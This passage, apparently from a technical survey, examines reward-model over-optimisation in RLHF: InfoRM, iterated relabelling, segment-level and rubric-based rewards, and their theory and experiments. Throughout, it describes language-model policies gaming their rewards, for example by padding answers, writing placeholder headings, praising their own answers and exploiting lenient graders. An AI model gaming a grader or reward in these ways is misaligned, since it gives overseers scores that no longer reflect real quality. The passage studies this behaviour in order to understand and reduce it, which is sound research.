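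An unusual answer isn't necessarily a bad one, so the detector could also flag real improvements. It might miss a persuasive false answer that looks ordinary. The distance penalty directly reduces the distance that the detector uses, so the low share of flagged answers under the penalty is weak evidence that the penalty works.

#### How well it worked

The team tested InfoRM on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4 to compare answers. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with ties making up the rest:

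| Comparison | Helpfulness prompts: wins, losses | Harmlessness prompts: wins, losses |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM against a standard reward model | 71%, 13% | 70%, 6% |
| InfoRM against a standard model with a KL penalty | 62%, 15% | 30%, 38% |
| InfoRM with the distance penalty against a standard model with a KL penalty | 65%, 11% | 34%, 27% |
| InfoRM with the distance penalty against an ensemble using the lowest score | 50%, 16% | 58%, 13% |

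InfoRM clearly improved results on helpfulness prompts. On harmlessness prompts, some hacking still appeared late in training, and without the distance penalty InfoRM did worse than an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. Its reported advantage over ensembles may be overstated, since the team apparently ran the ensembles without the small KL penalty that the 2023 experiments had found necessary with PPO. All these results come from the method's developers, and GPT-4 both judged quality and identified hacking.

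### Fresh labels during training

Another way to improve the reward model is to collect new judgements on the answers that the policy now writes, and retrain on them. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning law to predict how much this would help. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the total distance d, one round earns (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up all k rounds gives

R = d( α − β log d + β log k ).

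This is βd log k more than a single round over the same distance would give. With the invented coefficients used earlier, α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward at 25 nats is 0.98 after one long round and 4.4 after four short ones.

The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, as if the policy kept moving in a straight line. In the example, each of the four rounds covers 1.6 nats, but together they reach 25, because d is the square root of the KL. The formula can't hold for very large k, since it implies that ever shorter rounds would bring unlimited reward. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail below some minimum distance, but they don't know where. Even where it holds, new rounds don't change α, which they associate with ordinary noise in the reward model.

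Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of relabelling with a 410-million-parameter policy and mostly 70-million-parameter reward models. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers to 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once KL exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original fine-tuned model each round kept a positive gold reward even at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

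Training each new reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best. Using only the newest labels also prevented the collapse, so the benefit didn't come just from having more data. Combining the reward models from different rounds didn't clearly beat using the latest one, although ensembles of 160-million-parameter reward models came close to the results of training on all the labels.

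Restarting the policy each round also helped. Policies that continued from the previous round recovered poorly once they had over-optimised, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the old and new policies improved results, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

These experiments don't directly test Gao and colleagues' formula. The best procedure restarted the policy each round, so distance did not accumulate as the formula assumes. Continuing from the last policy is closer to that assumption, and it did worst. But those policies had already over-optimised, whereas the predicted gain comes from keeping each round short. The size of the improvement may also not carry over to larger projects, because the first reward model was trained on very few comparisons.

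Conservative training in an early stage may not prevent reward hacking in later ones. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on a fixed dataset made reasoning models hack more when they later trained on their own new answers. Relabelling also depends on people noticing what has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often develop the same blind spots instead of removing them.

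### Combining these controls with segment scores

A segment-level reward could use any of these controls, but the order of the calculations matters. Suppose one reward model scores an answer's two sentences 2 and −1, and another scores them −1 and 2. Adding each model's scores and then taking the lower total gives 1, but taking the lower score for each sentence and then adding gives −2.

Taking the lowest score for each sentence is better than taking the lowest total at catching a sentence that only one model scores too highly. But it also penalises every disagreement between the models, and longer answers contain more disagreements, so a policy trained this way might learn to write less. If five models make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 on each of ten sentences, taking the lowest score for each sentence lowers the total by 11.6 points on average, while taking the lowest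 total lowers it by 3.7.

If each sentence can earn up to 1 point and the scores are added up, a policy can still raise its total by writing more sentences, so the developer must also bound the total. An information bottleneck could in principle compress each sentence separately, and its detector might then locate the hacked sentence. Relabelling works with both whole-answer and segment-level rewards. Asking people to mark the faulty sentence would give the next reward model more specific information than asking them to choose between two whole answers, but would take more of their time.

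## Should a finer reward be harder to exploit in theory?

Theory gives no general reason to expect a segment-level reward to be harder to exploit than a whole-answer reward. If the segment scores only divide up a whole-answer score, the best policy and its exploits stay the same. If each segment has its own score with an independent error, optimisation takes much less computation, but a given amount of drift from the initial policy still yields about the same quality. Granularity matters more when segments share errors, when the aggregation rule favours long or short answers, or when labels show where an answer went wrong.

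### Dividing one score among the parts

A developer can build a segment-level reward from an ordinary reward model by scoring the unfinished answer after each segment and using the change in score as that segment's reward. Suppose the Apollo 11 reply's score starts at 0 and is 0.2 after "Great question!", 1.2 after the date and 0.3 after the wrong name. The rewards for the three sentences are then 0.2, 1.0 and −0.9, which add up to 0.3, the score of the whole reply.

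This works for any answer. Let s_k be the score after k of its T segments. Then

total reward = (s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (s_T − s_(T−1))

= s_T − s₀

= r(x, y) − a number that depends only on the prompt.

Every score between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The leftover number lowers every policy's average reward equally and doesn't affect the KL penalty. The best policy under the whole-answer reward is therefore still the best, and it still uses any exploits it used before.

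Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a more general result about shaping, the practice of giving a learner extra rewards for progress. Each extra reward must equal γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s and s′ are the situations before and after a step, the potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to a situation, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Any policy that is best with these extra rewards is also best without them. Dividing up a whole-answer score is a special case, in which the potential is the reward model's score for the unfinished answer and becomes zero once the answer ends. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, so each segment's reward can simply be the change in score.

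Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that lacked this form. Yang and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which an agent earned rewards for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the extra rewards around any loop must add up to zero to prevent this.

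Text has no such loops, because every new word makes the text longer. If training adds up segment scores, the best policy is therefore the same as it would be under a whole-answer reward equal to their sum. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) gives the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, and the formula depends on the step rewards only through their total. The question for summed segment scores is then whether their sum is a better or worse proxy for quality than a single score would be.

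#### What changes is the speed

Q-learning keeps a table of the estimated future reward for each action. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that adding potential-based rewards has exactly the same effect as changing the table's starting values. A good potential speeds up learning, and a bad one can slow it down.

PPO's value model predicts future reward. If its predictions were exact, splitting the score across segments would not change any token's advantage, because reward given early would reduce the predicted remaining reward by the same amount. Real value models are inexact, so splitting the score can make the updates less noisy. The policy may then pass the peak of the gold reward after fewer updates, so a stopping point that was safe with a whole-answer reward may come too late.

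The reward model may score unfinished answers inaccurately because, as Zhang (2025) points out in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, such answers lie outside its training distribution. The telescoping sum limits the harm. If the score after the first segment is 1 point too high, the first segment earns 1 point too much and the second 1 point too little. This can mislead the policy during training, but it can't change which policy is best. Zhang instead proposes using Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the whole-answer score among the answer's parts. Each part's share is its average contribution when combined with different sets of the other parts. The shares still add up to the same total, so this division doesn't remove exploits either.

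The guarantee requires the algorithm to credit each segment with its own reward and all the rewards that come after it. *Adaptive Segment-level Reward* (Li, Xiong et al., 2024) gives the example "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect." Suppose the score falls by 1 after "fruit" and rises by 1.8 at the end. An algorithm that credited each part only with its own change would discourage the policy from beginning this sentence, even though the full sentence is correct. It could also encourage an impressive opening that spoils the rest of the answer. The guarantee also fails if a separate network predicts each change directly, because its errors need not cancel.

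### Separate scores with independent errors

Suppose a reward model scores each of an answer's 16 segments. Each segment's true quality and the error in its score both have a variance of 1. All these quantities are independent and normally distributed, and the answer's quality is the average quality of its segments.

With best-of-4, a developer could generate four candidates for each segment and keep the one with the highest score, or generate four whole answers and keep the one with the highest average score. Both procedures generate 64 segments.

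| | Best-of-4 for each segment | Best-of-4 whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in average proxy reward | 1.46 | 0.36 |
| Rise in true quality | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| KL divergence | 10.2 nats | 0.64 nats |
| Rise in true quality per √KL | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The best of four draws from a bell curve averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. A segment's score has a standard deviation of √2, which gives the rise of 1.46. Averaging over 16 segments divides the standard deviation by four. In both cases, half the rise is true quality, because quality accounts for half the variance of the scores. By the standard best-of-n formula, each choice among four candidates adds 0.64 nats of KL divergence, and selecting by segment makes 16 such choices.

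Selecting by segment therefore raises quality four times as much but moves the policy four times as far, measured by the square root of KL. To reach the same KL of 10.2 nats with whole answers, the developer would have to choose among about 72,000 of them, and quality would rise by about 0.76, almost the same as the 0.73 from selecting by segment. In this model, finer scoring doesn't change how much quality the policy gains for a given drift. It does produce that drift from far less sampled text, since four answers' worth has roughly the effect of 72,000 whole answers. A developer who switches to segment scores and keeps n at 4 is therefore optimising much harder than before.

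Reinforcement learning benefits similarly. If the algorithm receives only the sum of the 16 scores, the signal for each segment includes the random variation of the other 15. The sum has a variance of 32, compared with 2 for a single segment's score, so the algorithm needs about 16 times as many samples to estimate that segment's effect equally well. Segment scores therefore help the policy find both real improvements and the reward model's errors sooner.

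Neither kind of selection lowers quality in this example, because the errors are independent of quality and have light tails. Real errors fit these assumptions less well, and either approach can work better depending on the errors.

Suppose a fifth of the error variance comes from a trait shared by all segments of an answer, such as a confident tone that the reward model overrates. Choosing the best of four whole answers then selects partly for tone, and raises quality by only 0.12. If the opening has already fixed the tone, all four candidates for the next segment share it, so it can't affect the choice between them. Selecting by segment then raises quality by 0.77, 1.7 times as much per √KL as selecting whole answers.

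A segment-level reward can be easier to exploit when the reward model overrates a particular phrase. If it overrates "Great question!" wherever it appears, a policy trained on the sum of the segment scores can collect the bonus 16 times by repeating the phrase 16 times. A whole-answer model might also overrate a single use of the phrase but still give a low score to an answer that repeats it 16 times, because its input includes all the repetitions. A segment model that takes the preceding text as input could also learn to penalise repetition, but only if its training data contained enough examples of it.

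### Adding, averaging or taking the minimum

Even accurate segment scores can lead to bad answers if the aggregation rule doesn't match what people want. Suppose a sound answer has four segments that score 0.6 each. The policy could raise the sum of the scores by adding four harmless but useless segments that score 0.3 each, or raise the mean by replacing the answer with one empty remark that scores 0.9 because nothing in it is wrong.

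| Answer | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sound segments | 2.4 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Four sound segments and four fillers | 3.6 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| One empty remark | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

The sum favours padding, while the average and the minimum favour the empty remark. No rule ranks the sound answer first.

Summing segment scores rewards padding whenever a filler segment scores above zero, so the zero point of the scale matters. Adding a constant to every whole-answer reward doesn't change how answers rank, but adding one to every segment score gives a larger bonus to answers with more segments. If we subtract 0.4 from every segment score in the example, the sound answer wins with 0.8, against 0.4 for the padded one and 0.5 for the empty remark. If we subtract 0.7 instead, the sound answer drops to −0.4 and the empty remark wins with 0.2. A developer can choose a good zero point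 only if useful segments reliably score higher than fillers.

Averaging removes the direct reward for padding, but it also penalises useful material that scores below the current average. A true and relevant sentence that scores 0.5 would lower the sound answer's average. Noise strengthens this preference for short answers. Suppose all segments are equally good, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest average among 100 one-segment answers would be about 2.5 points too high, compared with only about 0.6 points among 100 answers with 16 segments each. Best-of-n would therefore tend to pick the short answers, although they are no better.

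If the reward is the lowest segment score, an extra segment can never raise it and may lower it. With the same noise, the lowest of 16 equally good segments scores 1.8 points below its true quality on average, while a single segment's score is correct on average. The minimum does help against exploits, because overrating one segment doesn't raise the reward if another still scores low. To exploit this rule, a policy has to raise the score of every weak segment or leave those segments out. Yang and colleagues cite experiments on reasoning tasks in which replacing the sum with the minimum substantially reduced hacking.

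The best rule for combining segment scores depends on the task. One false step can invalidate a proof, so the minimum is a natural choice. A list of travel tips can still be useful with one weak tip, so a sum or an average fits better, along with some check on length or completeness. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) similarly warns that step-level feedback can produce overly long reasoning unless it is combined with constraints on the whole answer. A single whole-answer score needs no explicit rule, because the reward model learns from comparisons how much a weak or missing part matters. It may learn this badly, but the policy can't automatically get a higher reward by dividing its answer into more segments.

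### What labels for the parts can teach a reward model

The best argument that finer rewards should resist hacking is that finer labels are less correlated with irrelevant features such as length. Suppose a labeller prefers a long, correct answer to a short, wrong one. A reward model trained on that choice could learn to reward correctness or length, and if it rewards length, the policy will exploit that. If the labeller instead marks the wrong sentence, the label identifies which part to penalise, and length predicts the label much less well because a wrong sentence can be just as long as a right one.

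*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) makes the stronger claim that process reward models exclude shortcut solutions by constraining the information at each step. This can hold only if the shortcut shows up in a step and that step is labelled correctly.

#### Whole-answer labels can be enough

Jia and colleagues ask how many more labelled answers a learner needs if it sees only the total reward for each answer. They call this outcome supervision, while process supervision gives the reward for every step. Their method fits a reward function for single steps by making its totals match the observed ones. If each answer has H steps and n answers have labels, the error in the estimated value of any policy is at most about

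H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / n ).

Here |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The coverage coefficient C is the largest factor by which the new policy makes any choice in any situation more common than it was in the data.

Totals are enough, even though errors in the step scores could cancel. A model might score an opening 1 point too high and the continuation 1 point too low, which leaves the total correct. But if a different, correctly scored opening leads to the same situation, the same continuation makes the total 1 point too low, and the error shows up in the fit. The proof uses this idea to show that errors before and after any common situation must be nearly constant.

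Measuring coverage by single steps can be much more favourable than measuring it by whole sequences. Suppose a new policy doubles the probability of each choice in one particular 20-step sequence. The whole sequence becomes about a million times as likely, but C could still be as low as 2 if many other routes pass through the same situations.

This advantage mostly disappears for language models, because an unfinished answer contains its entire history, whereas a robot can reach the same spot by many routes. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, at the token level, coverage of single steps essentially reduces to coverage of whole answers. If an exploit's probability rises from 0.1% to 95.7%, as in the earlier KL penalty example, the coverage coefficient is at least 957. Standard guarantees for process supervision depend on the same coefficient, so step labels don't avoid the problem. The result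 suggests the two kinds of supervision are comparable, but it gives little assurance about either once the policy has drifted far.

#### The price of a single label

Jia and colleagues show that outcome supervision needs more data than process supervision by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps, which can still be large. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate the increase exactly, apart from logarithmic factors. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and an answer has H steps, a learner that sees only one label for the total needs about H times as many answers to reach the same accuracy as one that sees a label for every step. For 16-step answers, that means 16 times as many answers, but process supervision gives 16 labels per answer, so the total number of labels is about the same either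 way. This is the worst case, but they prove that no algorithm can avoid needing the extra answers in general, even when there are only two possible actions and the learner has nothing to learn about their consequences.

They find a much larger gap if an answer succeeds only when every step does. Learning from outcomes may then require on the order of 2^H answers for a problem with H steps, or 65,536 for 16 steps. If each step has an even chance of failing, almost every answer is labelled "failed", so the labels provide very little information about which steps were sound. Outcomes are more informative when the policy is already competent. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, 44% of 16-step answers succeed. Step labels are therefore most useful on long problems that the policy rarely solves.

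These results concern learning from a fixed set of answers. In RLHF with fresh labels, the policy also determines which answers are labelled next. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that outcome feedback is often sufficient in this setting too. However, it also gives a two-step problem where learning from outcome feedback needs exponentially more samples than learning from step feedback as the number of features in the reward grows. Fitting a reward model before choosing the policy, as RLHF does, can also fail completely in the worst case, because the learner may keep collecting answers that never reveal the reward model's mistake. The paper's algorithm avoids this by fitting the reward and the estimates of future reward together.

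All these theorems assume that the labels are correct on average and that the true reward is among the functions the learner considers. They measure how much a learner loses without information about the steps. They do not cover biases that labellers share, so they can't show that process labels prevent the hacking those biases cause.

#### Turning outcomes into step rewards

Developers often label steps without human annotators by having a model complete an unfinished solution many times and recording how often it succeeds. The success rate after a step estimates the step's Q-value, the reward expected from that point on. The change in success rate from before the step to after it estimates the step's advantage.

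Jia and colleagues prove that using exact advantages as rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, essentially because they telescope when summed, as changes in a score do, whereas using Q-values can change it. Suppose one line of reasoning has success rates of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 after its three steps, and another has 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. The rates sum to 2.4 and 1.9, so training on them favours the first line, which ends with the lower chance of success. The changes from a starting rate of 0.5 sum to 0.3 and 0.5, which correctly ranks the second line higher. Summed Q-values also reward delay, since an idle step that leaves the success rate at 0.8 adds another 0.8 to the total. In an example constructed by Jia and colleagues, training on Q-values loses at least a third of the maximum possible reward.

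Learned advantages have errors, and the guarantee weakens as those errors grow, the answer gets longer or coverage gets worse. Using advantages instead of Q-values removes one exploit that would exist even with perfect estimates, but estimation errors can still create others.

### Parts judged out of context

Yang and colleagues argue for coarser rewards in general because each added component gives the policy another thing to exploit, while sparse rewards offer fewer degrees of freedom. This is a fair objection to separately designed bonuses, such as one for words that make reasoning sound rigorous. It doesn't apply to dividing a whole-answer score among segments, which adds no new exploits if the shares add up to that score. Whether it applies to separately learned segment scores depends on how accurate they are.

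Li and colleagues propose a formula for the trade-off. If an answer has K segments, the total error is

(misfit within segments) + c²K,

where the misfit is the sum of squared differences between each token's true reward and its segment's reward, and c² is the noise variance in one score. Suppose an answer has eight tokens, four worth +1 each and four worth −1 each, and c² is 0.5. A single score of 0 for all eight gives an error of 8.5. Two segments divided at the right place give an error of 1, and eight token scores give 4. Two segments divided after the second token give 6.3, so poorly placed boundaries lose most of the benefit.

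The formula assumes that each token has its own true reward and that noise is the same for short and long segments. In Li and colleagues' measurements, the variance of token rewards was often 10 to 100 times that of whole-answer rewards, so very fine scoring may be worse than the formula suggests. The formula also measures average error, whereas optimisation selects for the largest errors. If each segment score has a 1% chance of being badly wrong, 15% of 16-segment answers contain at least one such score.

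Li and colleagues found that step scores were also less accurate than whole-answer scores on general tasks such as writing articles, even with well-trained process reward models. They attribute this to dividing answers at punctuation marks, which often don't correspond to meaningful steps. In the sentence about the bee, for example, the first clause is false on its own, but the second makes the whole statement true. Segment scores can also miss properties of the answer as a whole. Two plausible sentences may contradict each other, and an answer made entirely of good sentences may leave out a fact the user needed.

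Li and colleagues start a new segment where the token reward changes sharply, and train only on segments whose score has the same sign as the whole answer's. This could protect a good clause in a bad answer from punishment. But in the Apollo 11 reply, the whole answer scores +0.3 and the sentence with the wrong name scores −0.9, so training would ignore that sentence instead of discouraging it. A single reward for the whole answer might do worse, since it could reinforce the false sentence along with the rest.

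How much step labels add also depends on how strongly good steps correlate with good outcomes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training on outcomes alone can make a model's reasoning carry information about which steps are correct, provided that the outcome depends closely on those steps and the model can't predict it without reasoning. When the correlation is weak, a good outcome is weak evidence of good steps, so step labels can add a great deal. For example, a random guess on a multiple-choice question with four options is right a quarter of the time, however bad the reasoning.

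A judge can score each part after reading the whole answer, which avoids many mistakes about context while still locating the fault. Because the judge needs a complete answer, the policy can't use the scores to choose between candidate segments during generation. The developer still has to choose how to combine the scores, and the judge has to detect omissions as well as errors.

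## What happens when people or rubrics judge the parts of an answer separately?

Scoring the parts of an answer separately can train a better policy than one overall score, but policies exploit separate scores too, often by collecting easy points and missing what matters most. The parts can be pieces of text, such as sentences or phrases, or criteria, such as accuracy and relevance. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried both in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Most later work on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one, has scored answers by criterion.

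### A toxicity score for each sentence

The first experiment varied only where in the text the reward was applied. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue web sentences that tend to lead to toxic text. The reward came from Perspective, an automatic detector that rates text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The whole-answer reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the full continuation. The reward for each sentence was the toxicity of the text before the sentence was added minus its toxicity afterwards.

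The sentence rewards add up to the whole-answer reward minus a constant, so both rewards have the same best policy at any given KL weight. A gain from scoring sentences therefore comes from better learning towards the same target.

| | Toxicity (worst of four continuations) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Whole-answer reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence reward | 0.081 | 9.77 |

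Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger language model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing. The sentence reward did better on both measures, and toxicity fell faster during training.

Wu and colleagues tuned each run to reach a similar perplexity, which led to a KL weight of 0.3 for the whole-answer reward and 0.1 for the sentence reward. The weaker penalty may explain some of the drop in toxicity. It can't easily explain the lower perplexity, since weakening the penalty generally raised perplexity in their runs. Sentence rewards probably helped the policy learn. It's unknown whether they made hacking more or less likely, because Perspective supplied both the reward and the test, so a policy that learned to write insults Perspective misses would also have scored well.

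### Marking the errors in long answers

The second experiment used human labels. The policy, a T5 model fine-tuned on 1,000 human-written answers, answered ambiguous factual questions using passages from Wikipedia. Annotators marked each stretch of its answers that contained an error, chose its type, and noted any missing information.

Two annotators rarely marked exactly the same words, but they usually agreed on which sentence or clause was at fault. Wu and colleagues therefore chose a different unit for each kind of error, and trained three reward models:

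| Reward model | Unit | Annotators agreed | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (also repetition and incoherence) | Sub-sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% | 69.6% |
| Facts | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | Whole answer | 85% | 70.9% of pairs |

The first two gave +1 to each unit they classed as free of errors and −1 to every other unit. The third gave one score at the end of the answer. The reward used in training was a weighted sum of these scores, with weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness, minus a KL penalty.

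The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. About 68% of the labelled training sentences had no factual error, so a facts model that approved everything would have been right about that often. A reward model trained on the same annotators' choices between whole answers predicted only 57.2% of those choices. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overall quality is harder to judge than a specific fault. But the completeness model had an easier test, because its pairs came from an automatic comparison with the annotators' corrected answers rather than from direct human choices.

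Annotators took about six minutes per question, whether they marked the errors in one answer or compared four answers in pairs, so marking errors took longer per answer.

#### What human evaluators found

Annotators then judged answers to 200 new questions. Answers from the policy with three reward models had fewer factual errors than those from any other system in the comparison. The policy trained on whole-answer preferences also made fewer factual errors than the starting model, but it produced more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text than before training. On completeness, the results for the policy with three reward models were:

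| Compared with | More complete | Tie | Less complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.0% | 65.5% | 11.5% |
| Model fine-tuned on human answers to all the training questions | 22.0% | 61.0% | 17.0% |
| Policy trained on whole-answer preferences | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% |

When annotators compared overall quality, they preferred the policy trained with three reward models in 30.5% of cases (61 answers) and the preference-trained policy in 24.5% (49 answers), with ties in the rest. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size. The evidence that the policy with three reward models does better on particular faults is stronger than the evidence that it is better overall.

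It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from assigning scores to specific places in the answer, because the two policies differed in their labels, number of reward models, units of scoring and KL weight. The preference reward model was also a weak baseline, with accuracy only slightly above chance.

### Three rewards that hold each other back

Wu and colleagues found that the three reward models competed. The relevance reward rose for the first 250 steps and then fell, while the completeness reward did the opposite. A policy can make an answer more complete by adding background from the passages, but the relevance model often penalises background. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 cut the average length of answers from 110 to 75 and made them less factual and less complete.

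To see what each reward model contributed, the team removed them one at a time. In this table, the relevance and facts columns give the share of units that the reward model classed as free of errors:

| Rewards used in training | Relevance | Facts | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 97 |
| All three | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 102 |
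| No relevance | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 179 |
| No facts | 0.72 | 0.64 | −0.18 | 78 |
| No completeness | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages into its answers. Summing segment scores encourages this padding. Since 77% of sentences passed the facts model, an average sentence added about 0.27 to the reward, even if the answer didn't need it. Without the facts reward, the policy answered directly but ignored the passages and invented a great deal. Without the completeness reward, its answers were short and accurate but left out relevant information.

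The relevance model only just restrained the padding. A true but irrelevant sentence gains 0.5 if the facts model marks it correct and loses 0.3 for each sub-sentence, so its net reward is −0.1 with one comma and +0.2 with none. Wu and colleagues don't report a policy that learned to drop its commas, but one trained for longer might have learned to exploit such a gap.

They did not look for over-optimisation. For each question-answering run, they kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation questions, and people judged only the final policies. If human approval had peaked earlier and then fallen, these measurements would not have shown it.

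### From error types to rubrics

Three criteria leave many qualities unrewarded, and removing one of them shows how readily a policy sacrifices whatever no reward protects. A rubric extends the list. For each prompt, a person or a language model writes a set of criteria, often with weights. During training another language model, the grader, reads the complete answer and decides which criteria it meets. The usual reward is

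reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria).

Some rubrics also include faults, which lower the reward if the answer contains them.

Rubrics became popular in 2025 and 2026 for training on medical advice, scientific explanation and other tasks where no program can check the answer. Developers can see which criteria an answer passed, which they can't see from a single learned score. But the policy usually receives only the total score at the end of the answer, so a rubric, unlike sentence rewards, does not help with credit assignment.

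The weighted sum can favour an answer that leaves out the most important point. Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever, and the rubric has five criteria of equal weight. One is to state clearly when the baby needs urgent care, and the others concern fluids, clothing, rest and taking the temperature. An answer that covers everything except urgent care scores 0.8, while one that explains urgent care well but otherwise only mentions fluids scores 0.4.

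### Rubric rewards over-optimise too

Two studies trained policies long enough to see quality rise and then fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on prompts from other datasets and had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers. They used Claude's grades as the gold reward.

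On medical prompts, the gold reward of the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. On science prompts, the gold reward fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Late in training, answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but contained little information. Every late science answer also reached the length limit, so missing endings may account for part of the fall on science prompts.

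Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern with a different policy, Qwen2.5-7B, but only with a weak grader. They tested the policy on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a better grader, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the score rose until about step 350 and then stayed level. This resembles Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models postpone the decline. The decline might still begin later, so the result doesn't show that a strong grader prevents it.

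In both studies the gold reward came from language models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel of three frontier models with medical and science experts, and found that the panel agreed with the experts about as much as experts agree with one another. But the answers in that check came from older GPT-4 models, not from policies trained to score well with a grader.

### What the policies exploited

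#### Mistakes by the grader

At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the grader that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader at a similar rate to the 7-billion-parameter policy.

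The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size: the grader accepted part of a criterion as the whole, such as a dose without its required warning; it gave credit for a claim that the answer only implied; or it accepted something on the same topic in place of the specific point. The mix hardly changed during training or between graders, but the weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one. On answers from the untrained model, it had wrongly passed only two to four times as many criteria. The two counts use slightly different definitions, but they suggest that a test on ordinary answers understates how much worse a weak grader becomes under optimisation.

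Some policies target the grader more directly. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models added long, favourable evaluations of their own answers. Wang and colleagues group the exploitation of rubric graders with other attacks in which a policy manipulates its evaluator.

A developer could stop training before these exploits take over, but can't tell when to stop from the grader's own score. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that requires no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is hidden. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

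#### Gaps in the rubric

Even a perfect grader would still be applying an imperfect rubric. When a policy had been given medical training with the strong grader, the panel preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, ratings for completeness rose by 1.07 after training, but ratings fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

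Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what rubrics contain. In their sample, 90.2% of the weight went to the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% went to avoiding faults or to verified correctness. Listing what a good answer should mention is easy, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

The reversal may be somewhat exaggerated. The panel's instructions for judging without a rubric were to mark down answers that list many items and get several wrong, which is the trained policy's typical failure. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once and didn't test whether changing the balance of criteria would fix the problem.

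### Separate criteria against one overall score

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the weighted sum directly, by keeping the criteria word for word and changing only how the reward combines them. The policies were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The paper reports two scores for medical answers. Coverage is the share of a detailed HealthBench rubric that the answer meets. Appropriateness uses separate criteria agreed by physicians, for example that the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. These are the results for the smaller policy:

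| Reward in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Credit only for a complete group of criteria | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from a grader that reads the list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 | 35.0 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose while appropriateness fell by more than half. Most of the drop came within the first 50 steps, so there was no long period of improvement before the decline. The trained policy answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

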